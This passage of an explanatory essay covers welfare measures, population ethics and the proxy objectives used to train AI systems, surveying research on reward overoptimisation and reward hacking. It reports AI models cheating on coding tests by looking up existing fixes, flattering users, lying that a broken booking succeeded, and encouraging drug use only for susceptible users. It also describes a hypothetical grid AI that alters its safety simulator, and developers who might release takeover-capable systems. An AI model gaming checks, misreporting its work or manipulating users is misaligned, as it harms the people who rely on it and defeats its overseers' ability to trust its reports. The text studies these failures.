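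Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, shows that one can reach the same conclusion without believing that only the total matters.

1. Start with world A. A slightly lower quality of life, 99 instead of 100, would be worth accepting if enough extra people could live at that level.
2. The same is true of going from 99 to 98, and of every later step.
3. A finite number of such steps leads from 100 down to 1.
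4. If each world is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

Parfit came to think that the steps fail because such worlds are only *imprecisely* comparable. Einstein and Bach may be roughly equal in genius without being exactly equal. Likewise, the world at 99 may be neither better nor worse than the one at 100, and a series of such steps can end in a world that is clearly worse. Parfit thought this imprecision could come from a conflict between the quantity of welfare and the best things in life, such as art and deep love, which disappear along the way. Arrhenius doubts that they have to disappear, since people in world Z might have just as much of them as people in world A, along with far more pain.

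Maximising average happiness avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has its own absurd result. If ten people each have a happiness level of 100, adding one person in torment at −100 lowers the average to about 82, while adding ten people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75. Maximising the average therefore favours creating the tormented person over the ten people with good lives. According to Arrhenius, impossibility theorems prove that no theory can escape the Repugnant Conclusion, or something worse, without giving up some principle that seems obviously true. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists signed a statement that a theory of population need not avoid it to be acceptable.

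Everyone in world Z has a life worth living, so world Z is not bad for the people in it. But moving there from world A would be terrible for the ten billion people whose welfare would fall from 100 to 1. Someone who thinks world Z is better can still refuse to impose it on them, but a government that only maximised total welfare could not.

### The utility monster

Maximising total happiness can also harm people when the population is fixed, although it often favours the poor. Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, points out that Elon Musk would not notice losing a billion dollars, which could give 10,000 working-class people $100,000 each. The argument relies on diminishing returns to money.

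Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets just as much happiness from each additional resource as from the first. If a loaf gives a hungry person 5 units of happiness and always gives the monster 500, maximising total happiness means giving every loaf to the monster while everyone else starves.

Although it is hard to picture a human being like that, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that conscious computer programs, if they are possible, could come close. Programs can be copied quickly, could think thousands of times faster than people, and would not need housing or food. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Such minds might also have stronger pleasures, because engineers would not have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that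 evolved in animals. Natural selection would have favoured making injury hurt more intensely than any meal pleases, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters as much.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this fails to distinguish a single being whose interests outweigh ours from many beings whose interests do so collectively. Most people already accept that the interests of a million strangers can outweigh those of one person, so numbers alone would be enough to give digital minds the larger claim, even if none were happier than we are.

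Shulman and Bostrom state that, once such beings exist, simple utilitarianism implies that people should hand over all their resources and perish if they are no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and instead suggest giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, that 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times everything people have today.

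### Would utilitarians choose AI systems over people?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this is already a practical danger, because many influential people at AI companies lean towards maximising total wellbeing. These people could be dangerous without wanting humanity to go extinct. Suppose the public votes to keep people in control of AI systems, and some developers think this would waste an immense amount of future happiness. They might release systems capable of taking over and accept the risk that humanity would not survive. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) raises the related fear that granting moral standing to AI models would provide a pretext for neglecting human needs.

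Someone who maximises expected total wellbeing would accept a high risk of everyone dying if the possible gain were large enough. For example, human control might be certain to produce 1 unit of wellbeing, while handing over control would produce 100 if it went well and 0 if everyone died and no happy machines replaced them. The maximiser would hand over control even with a 98 per cent chance of producing nothing, because the expected total would be 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, compared with 1 under human control.

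A utilitarian can reply that the same calculation supports waiting. If ten years of safety research would raise the chance of success from 2 to 50 per cent, it would multiply the expected total by 25, and a ten-year delay loses very little by comparison. An AI system that escapes human control may also care about nobody's happiness, and nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy. These are strong reasons against rushing, but they depend on the facts. If utilitarians became confident that the machines were happy and safe to release, they would have to favour the machines whenever people stood in the way.

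A utilitarian can also defend impartiality on the grounds that it required slave owners to count the interests of the people they owned. AI Frontiers prefers Eigenism, a theory on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a principle would not reliably favour people. An AI system that works beside us every day may be more closely tied to our lives than a stranger on another continent. For how common the extreme view is, AI Frontiers relies on one researcher's estimate rather than a survey. Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

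### Measuring what people are free to do

Sen and Nussbaum propose judging how people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Someone fasting and someone starving may be equally hungry, but the person fasting could eat. This *capability approach* handles several of the cases above. Under it, the Andhra Pradesh women are worse off for lacking clean water, however they feel about it, and the tanks are bad for people if nobody can get out.

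Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each. Plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. Thresholds also restrain a maximiser, which gains nothing by giving more resources to a utility monster that already has enough. Sen leaves the choice of capabilities and their weights to public debate, which respects people's judgement but gives officials no ready formula.

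Measuring capabilities raises the same problem. Freedom consists partly of options that people do not take, and those rarely show up in statistics. The HDI is meant to reflect capabilities, yet the confinement regime scored well on it. Counting options directly is no better, because a regime could lock people in their houses, give them forty brands of soap and report that choice had increased. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that a few seemingly plausible principles about freedom of choice imply this rule of counting options, and they took the result as a reason to doubt the principles.

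It is more promising to ask people what they could do if they wanted to, such as leave the house alone or see a doctor. The answers are easier to check than a happiness score, though frightened people may not answer honestly. But a ministry that targets the share of people above each threshold has the same reason as Chicago's schools to help those just below it and neglect those far below. A hedonist will add that capabilities can improve while people become lonelier and sadder, since they may not enjoy what they are free to do.

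Capabilities have one advantage over happiness as an objective. People who can really vote, protest, sue and emigrate can stop a policy that is ruining their lives, while people kept content in tanks cannot object to their government. This protection lasts only while those freedoms are real. A regime that scores itself on the number of elections it holds can score well by holding a rigged election every year.

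## What do AI systems do when trained on stand-ins for what people want?

Engineers who build an AI system choose what it should predict or which results will earn it a higher score, much as a government chooses a target. Governments usually announce their targets, but the people an AI system affects may never hear about the engineers' choice.

Many American health systems use software to pick out patients who should get extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used program of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected for help, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if the program had treated equally sick people alike.

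The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Sick people usually cost more, but someone who struggles to see a doctor costs little however ill they are. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees doctors regularly and costs $8,000 a year, while the other rarely gets an appointment and costs $3,000. If a hospital offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $5,000, only the first person gets it, even if both predictions are exactly right. Black patients had less access to care, so the program systematically underestimated their needs, and more cost records would not have corrected this.

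The patients the program selected did get help, so a hospital may still have done better with it than without it. But it did less good than selecting people by illness would have, and the loss was serious for the Black patients who missed out. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

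### How a chatbot gets its objective

Hospitals decided what to do with the health program's predictions, whereas chatbot developers use predictions of what people will like to change how the chatbot itself behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods in general use. A developer starts with a *language model*, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then typically takes these steps.

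1. The developer trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
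5. The developer adds other signals, such as whether computer code passes its tests, what another AI system thinks of an answer, or whether users click "thumbs up".

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the formula

chance that a person prefers answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Every signal used in training is a proxy for something else.

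| Signal | What the developer measures | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | What the writers produced | What a good adviser would say |
| Comparisons | Which answer a rater likes better | Which answer is better for the user |
| Reward model | What raters would probably choose | What raters do choose |
| Automatic checks | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the code does its job |
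| AI judges | Another model's verdict | A careful person's verdict |
| Users' clicks | Whether the user was pleased | Whether the conversation did the user good |

For welfare, the largest leap is relying on raters' comparisons of answers, because a rater usually reads an answer once and never learns what happened to anyone who followed it. The reward model trained on these comparisons then adds its own errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs containing a good answer and an answer designed to exploit the scoring. On average, each model preferred the good answer between 67.5 and 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Larger reward models were not reliably better.

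Automatic checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they are narrow. As Wang and colleagues point out, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards a correct guess with invented reasoning as much as a valid proof.

Developers often limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from where it started. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which adds up, over all possible answers,

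new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives one 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The objective in step 4 becomes the reward model's score minus some multiple of the divergence.

### When the true score starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this score to choose between answers, trained smaller reward models on those choices, and optimised a language model against the smaller models.

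They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in step 4. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the language model alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

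Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out how many answers it takes to reach each point.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
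| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | −1.25 |

Picking the answer this proxy rates best out of 150 brings a large gain, which does not disappear completely until the choice is among 24 million. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning can optimise the proxy much further, because each step builds on the last.

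Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner than a smaller one, but only two sizes were tested. The paper attributes most of the decline to extremal divergence. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

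The experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what is good for people, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If human raters like flattery, a gold model that imitates them perfectly will give flattery high scores, so the gold score could rise while users' lives get worse.

### What later work changed

Researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to these methods' results.

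Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether penalising a model for moving away from its original version guarantees a good result. They treat the proxy score as true value plus an error, and the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one nonsensical answer a million points. A language model that produces it once in 100,000 replies raises its average score by 10, even if its other replies don't change. The penalty for such a rare change is tiny, and users gain nothing. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates this result, which leaves people about as well off as they were before training.

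Kwa and colleagues prove that if very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true value, loosening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. Very large errors did seem to be that rare in the two reward models they tested. They searched for high-scoring text, and using the best they found in 1 per cent of replies would have required a divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. But Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, which suggests that errors in practice are related to true value. Kwa and colleagues think so too.

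Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the premise that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a worse result than the ordinary behaviour did. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them were stuck. In another simulation, a system gave insulin to simulated diabetics under a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin.

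The table gives the true scores, where higher is better. The last column shows the best result when the system was also penalised for straying from ordinary behaviour or from the situations that behaviour leads to.

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
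| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The same faulty proxies did harm in every case when the system pursued them without restraint, but did some good when it stayed close to what people already did. The results also depend on how closeness is measured. A system that gives slightly too little insulin each time hardly differs from a good one in any single action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. For insulin, penalising unusual blood sugar levels worked much better than the standard chatbot penalty, which compares actions.

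How hard a developer can safely push also depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule in which the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. The rule fitted their experiments closely. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent, because ln M doubles and the square root of 2 is 1.41. Allowing much more divergence than ln M adds nothing to the possible gain and risks over-optimisation.

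### Cheating on automatic checks

Researchers have measured reward hacking in current models most thoroughly in programming, because they can inspect what a model did to pass a test. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined successful attempts at software tasks. On one benchmark, they counted the solved tasks in which at least one success came from cheating. Models often cheated by finding the official solution in the project's saved history.

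| Developer | Earlier model | Next | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues warn that the models ran under different conditions, so the figures describe these tests and not a fixed trait of each model. A model that stops cheating may also fail tasks it used to pass, which removes those tasks from the count. On the tasks that both Fable models passed, though, the cheating rate fell from 67 to 11 per cent. The rise suggests that more capable models find more ways to cheat, but the fall shows that they need not cheat more.

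Other tests found very different rates of cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the training encouraged cheating in that family. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that earlier reports of cheating by Claude no longer apply to recent versions. Yet Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that the same model had looked up the existing fix in 57 per cent of 731 attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another, so finding no cheating in one test is only weak evidence that a model won't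 cheat in others.

The direct harm from this kind of cheating is usually small. A model that is good at finding old answers doesn't help someone whose program has a new bug. That person will probably notice that the program still doesn't work, whereas bad personal advice is harder to detect.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

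OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If a developer halves the weight of the main signal and counts the feedback in full, the flattering answer scores half a point higher overall. With a tradeoff proxy, adding a relevant feature to the objective can therefore make the result worse if it upsets the balance between the others.

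The checks before release relied on similar measures. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when test results are good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

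The episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, provide cleaner evidence that people reward flattery. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, and randomly assigned each person a flattering or non-flattering version. People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were keener to use it again. They also became more convinced they were right, and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

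Flattery was also common in models other than GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Forum readers are not always right, and the experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they lost friends. Still, when raters prefer flattering answers, the reward model learns that preference, and training then strengthens it.

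### Models that target the most persuadable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how much training on users' clicks could change a model's behaviour. They used simulated users because exposing real people to the resulting models would have been unethical. They started with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on their feedback, and repeated the process.

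In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft, and gave it good ratings if it supported giving in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do so. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that did not work. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot began telling them that the booking had succeeded.

Not all real users reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The average rating helps to explain why. Suppose 98 users give a responsible chatbot 8 out of 10, and another 2 give it 3 because it won't support their drug use, for an average of 7.90. If the chatbot starts encouraging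 their drug use and those two give it 10, the average rises to 8.04, although they are worse off and everyone else is treated as before.

Standard remedies worked poorly. Even when ordinary safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second AI system remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling instead. General tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

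Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for how the simulated users responded, and concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they cannot show how often it happens in commercial products.

### Does approval go with later welfare?

A weaker version of the same conflict appears in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe examples of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential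 for such harm got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give lower scores to exchanges with this potential.

Asking people again later would catch only some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found a group of users who had sent personal messages written by the chatbot and often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Another group had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group still believed the theories and expressed no regret. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help the first group more than the second.

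For most people, the gap between approval and welfare may mean only that AI advice does them little good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice, which a developer measuring uptake would count as a great success. But their long-term wellbeing was not significantly different from that of people who had chatted with it casually.

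But AI advice can compare well with the alternatives. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' answers with the most popular replies on Reddit and ranked the chatbots' answers higher for effectiveness and warmth. People also do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it justified the advice badly.

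### Wellbeing as a benchmark or a training goal

Some researchers now directly score AI systems on how well they support human wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) gives judges a list of weighted questions about each answer. An answer earns 0.25 points for being concise, 0.5 for giving references for facts, 1 for considering long-term effects and 3 for mentioning any principle from the relevant area of flourishing, such as relationships or health. Mentioning a principle is worth six times as much as giving references. This weighting may do no harm when researchers use the list to compare existing chatbots, but if a developer trained a model on it, the easiest way to raise the score would be to add remarks about purpose and virtue to every answer.

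*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) evaluates whole conversations instead of single answers. One AI system plays a user who adapts to what the chatbot says, and another judges whether the chatbot did something desirable or avoided something harmful. This could reveal flattery that builds up over several exchanges. However, a simulated user has no job or marriage for the conversation to affect, so the benchmark measures behaviour that its designers expect to help people, not whether that behaviour actually helps them.

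Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer at least one version of their chatbots trained for long-term wellbeing. Users who chose it could ask it to act as a coach who challenges them or as an assistant who just does what they ask. Developers would measure results such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. These results are closer to welfare than clicks are, but they arrive late and have many causes. If someone gets a better job six months after a conversation about their career, it is hard to know whether the advice helped, and harder to know which sentence did. Developers use clicks partly because they arrive at once and relate to a particular answer.

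Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer quick signals. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that they profit when people spend more time with a chatbot, especially if it carries advertising. A company might therefore lose a customer if its chatbot helped that person make friends. The paper also warns that chatbots may end up manipulating people's emotions to keep them talking.

### How much harm training on approval has done

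Training on human approval has also made language models far more useful. Anderson and colleagues, despite their criticisms, credit it with teaching models to follow instructions, explain things clearly and write working code. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That comparison alone proves little about welfare, because the training rewards the answers people prefer. But on a separate test of truthfulness, the trained models also gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

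Most of the known failures were mild, and developers corrected several of them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and cheating on software tasks fell sharply in later models. But Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of worse cases, in which people's delusions grew over weeks of conversation with a chatbot and some ended up in hospital or jail. Such reports cannot establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but the harm they describe is too serious to count as annoyance.

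Past corrections reassure us mainly about failures that many people can see. Millions of users could notice that GPT-4o had started to praise everything they said. A chatbot that gave good advice to 98 per cent of its users but encouraged the rest to keep taking drugs would attract far fewer complaints, and the users it harmed would give it the highest ratings.

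## Would a far more capable AI maximising welfare measures create a bad world?

The chatbots that flattered people or encouraged drug use could only talk, whereas a system that could run a health service, control the media or alter people's brains would have many more ways to raise a measure of welfare. Some of those ways might be terrible for people. The argument that greater capability turns a tolerable measure into a disastrous one goes as follows.

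1. People give an AI system a fixed measure of welfare to maximise, and the measure differs somewhat from true value.
2. A more capable system can bring about more kinds of world, including many unlike any in which people checked the measure.
3. In some of those worlds the measure is higher than in any good world, although life there is wretched or nobody is left alive.
4. The system brings about the world with the highest score, which is one of these.
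5. By then, people can no longer stop the system or change the measure.

Suppose the measure is the average answer to a life-satisfaction survey. Today the average is 7 and the true value is 50. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the system can do | Policy with the highest score | Average answer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise ministries | Better clinics and more therapy | 7.6 | 60 |
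| Also control schools and media | Teach people to expect little from life | 8.5 | 45 |
| Also alter people's brains | Make everyone answer 10 | 10 | 2 |

The objective is the same in every row. A developer who tested the system while it could only advise ministries would have seen a real improvement.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that evidence for one step on a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the others. They also argue that greater capability does not by itself mean greater danger, because danger depends on how freely a system can act, what it has access to and how good the safeguards are. A system that knew how to alter brains but could only write reports for a minister might never get past the first row.

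### Is human value fragile?

The claim that some high-scoring worlds would be worthless owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. *Value is Fragile* argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail, and gives three examples. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that did not care whether its feelings were about anything real might feel that it had helped a friend without having done so. Machines that valued discovery but not consciousness might learn a great deal without any conscious being to enjoy it.

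Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not make a maximiser get bored or realise that its objective was a mistake. It would explore only as much as exploring helped it score higher, so once it had found an experience that scored 99 out of 100, it would have little reason to look for another. It would also use its present objective to judge any proposed change to that objective. If the objective gave no weight to novelty, the machine would have no reason to add any.

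Whether losing one component of value destroys all the value depends on how the components combine. Suppose a life has five components, including novelty, each at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing novelty lowers the life's value from 0.9 to 0.72 if that value is the average of the components, but from 0.59 to 0 if it is their product. Consciousness plausibly works like a factor in a product, since nothing can feel good without it. Novelty is less clear, and a hedonist might think that endlessly repeating a blissful experience is a splendid future.

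Yudkowsky does not claim that every omission would be disastrous. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most harm, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. This makes value seem less fragile than the slogan suggests, because the aliens could differ from us in many other ways.

Elsewhere, though, Yudkowsky has claimed that even small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports the AI researcher Katja Grace's reply that the usual examples are a very particular kind of small change, one that removes something important altogether. Giving it slightly too little weight may do much less harm, as in the health and freedom example, where doubling the weight on health made people only slightly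 worse off.

Grace has also pointed out that image generators learned from photographs what faces look like, and they include noses without anyone having listed the parts of a face. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated concept from examples. But a generator produces typical faces, whereas the image that gets the highest possible score from a face detector can look like static. An AI system that aimed for ordinary good lives would be like the generator, while one that maximised a "good life" score would be like someone searching for the image that the detector scores highest.

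Carlsmith thinks the best general argument for fragility is extremal divergence. If the link between a measure and true value disappears far from familiar conditions, a maximal score is no evidence of a good world, and we should expect a world about as good as one picked at random. Carlsmith does not find this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the link disappears.

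The argument that slight differences in values would ruin the future also seems to apply to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept endless repetition or life in an experience machine. Traditional and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power a traditional utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would empty it. By this argument, most people would ruin the future by one another's standards. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, though Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown this. Carlsmith still expects that a great many people would produce something far better than a worthless universe. If that's right, values can differ to some extent without ruining the future, and some AI systems with imperfect values may be within that range.

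### Why true value should fall and not rise

People do not necessarily end up worse off when a measure diverges from true value. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong separates two claims that people often conflate when discussing Goodhart's law. It is true by definition that maximising a proxy achieves less true value than maximising true value directly, but not that true value eventually falls as the proxy rises.

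Armstrong shows this by constructing a second goal from any proxy U and any goal V that suffers from the problem:

V′ = 2U − V

| Proxy U | Goal V | Goal V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 22 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 15 | 65 |

V and V′ both match the proxy at first. As the proxy rises, V rises more slowly and then falls, while V′ exceeds the proxy by a growing margin. Someone whose true goal was V′ would welcome the increase in the proxy. So the existence of a gap between proxy and goal cannot explain why we expect harm, and the explanation must depend on something particular about what people value.

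One reply on the same page is that V′ is defined using the proxy. If U is national income and V is human flourishing, V′ is twice national income minus flourishing, which nobody wants. When people choose a proxy only because it correlated with their goal in the past, they have no particular reason to expect the correlation to hold under very different conditions. This is a fair objection to the construction, but it explains only why the correlation would disappear, not why people would end up worse off.

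A better explanation is that the present world is unusually good for people compared with most of the ways a powerful system could rearrange it. People need air, water, food, company and temperatures within a narrow range. A large change made without regard to those needs is much more likely to remove one of them than to improve them all. If the present world were worse for people than a random one, changes made with the same disregard would tend to improve it.

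Armstrong also observes that the outcome depends on how the ingredients of value combine. In the world that started with 3 units of health and 3 of freedom, maximising health raises it to 4.25 and reduces freedom to 0.

| True value is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two | 3 | 0 |
| Their sum | 6 | 4.25 |
| The higher of the two | 3 | 4.25 |

Maximising a partial measure of welfare would be fairly safe if one excellent thing could make up for the absence of everything else. Human lives are mostly not like that, since excellent health does not compensate someone for a lifetime in a cell. But there are natural cases where maximising a proxy does work. Armstrong gives the example of a utilitarian who cares about total or average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst off as a proxy. Raising the lowest level of welfare without limit must eventually raise the average too,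 because nobody can be below the lowest level.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

If good worlds are rare, the designer of an objective has to specify which worlds are good. Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much the designer would have to specify, starting with two ways of acting without knowing anything about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, the agent knows nothing about the world. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and stay there, so people keep roughly what they had. The researchers call the value of this outcome the *contemporary value*. In the second, an extremely capable agent pursues an objective that has nothing to do with people, such as the output of a random network applied to camera images. It would work hard to rearrange the world to suit that objective, and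 the result would probably contain little that anyone cares about. The researchers call the value of this outcome the *primordial value*. They measure true value on a scale from −1 to 1, and in the cases that concern them, the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is well above it.

They define a catastrophe as an expected value below some threshold between the two, which is broader than the ordinary definition. If the contemporary value is 0.5, the threshold could be 0.49, and a small loss would count as a catastrophe. A theorem about catastrophe in this sense is therefore not necessarily about ruined lives.

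This model assumes that random behaviour is safe because doing great harm takes skill. One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it typed at random, engineers would reject its changes. Now suppose it is highly competent and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The system loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage figures improve until the whole grid fails. The assumption that random behaviour is safe is less convincing for a system that already sets patients' drug doses, because random choices there could kill people.

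Their main theorem is easiest to follow in a simple version, where every outcome is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. Let v be the share of outcomes that are good, t the threshold, and p the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. The designer must then supply at least this many bits of information about what people want:

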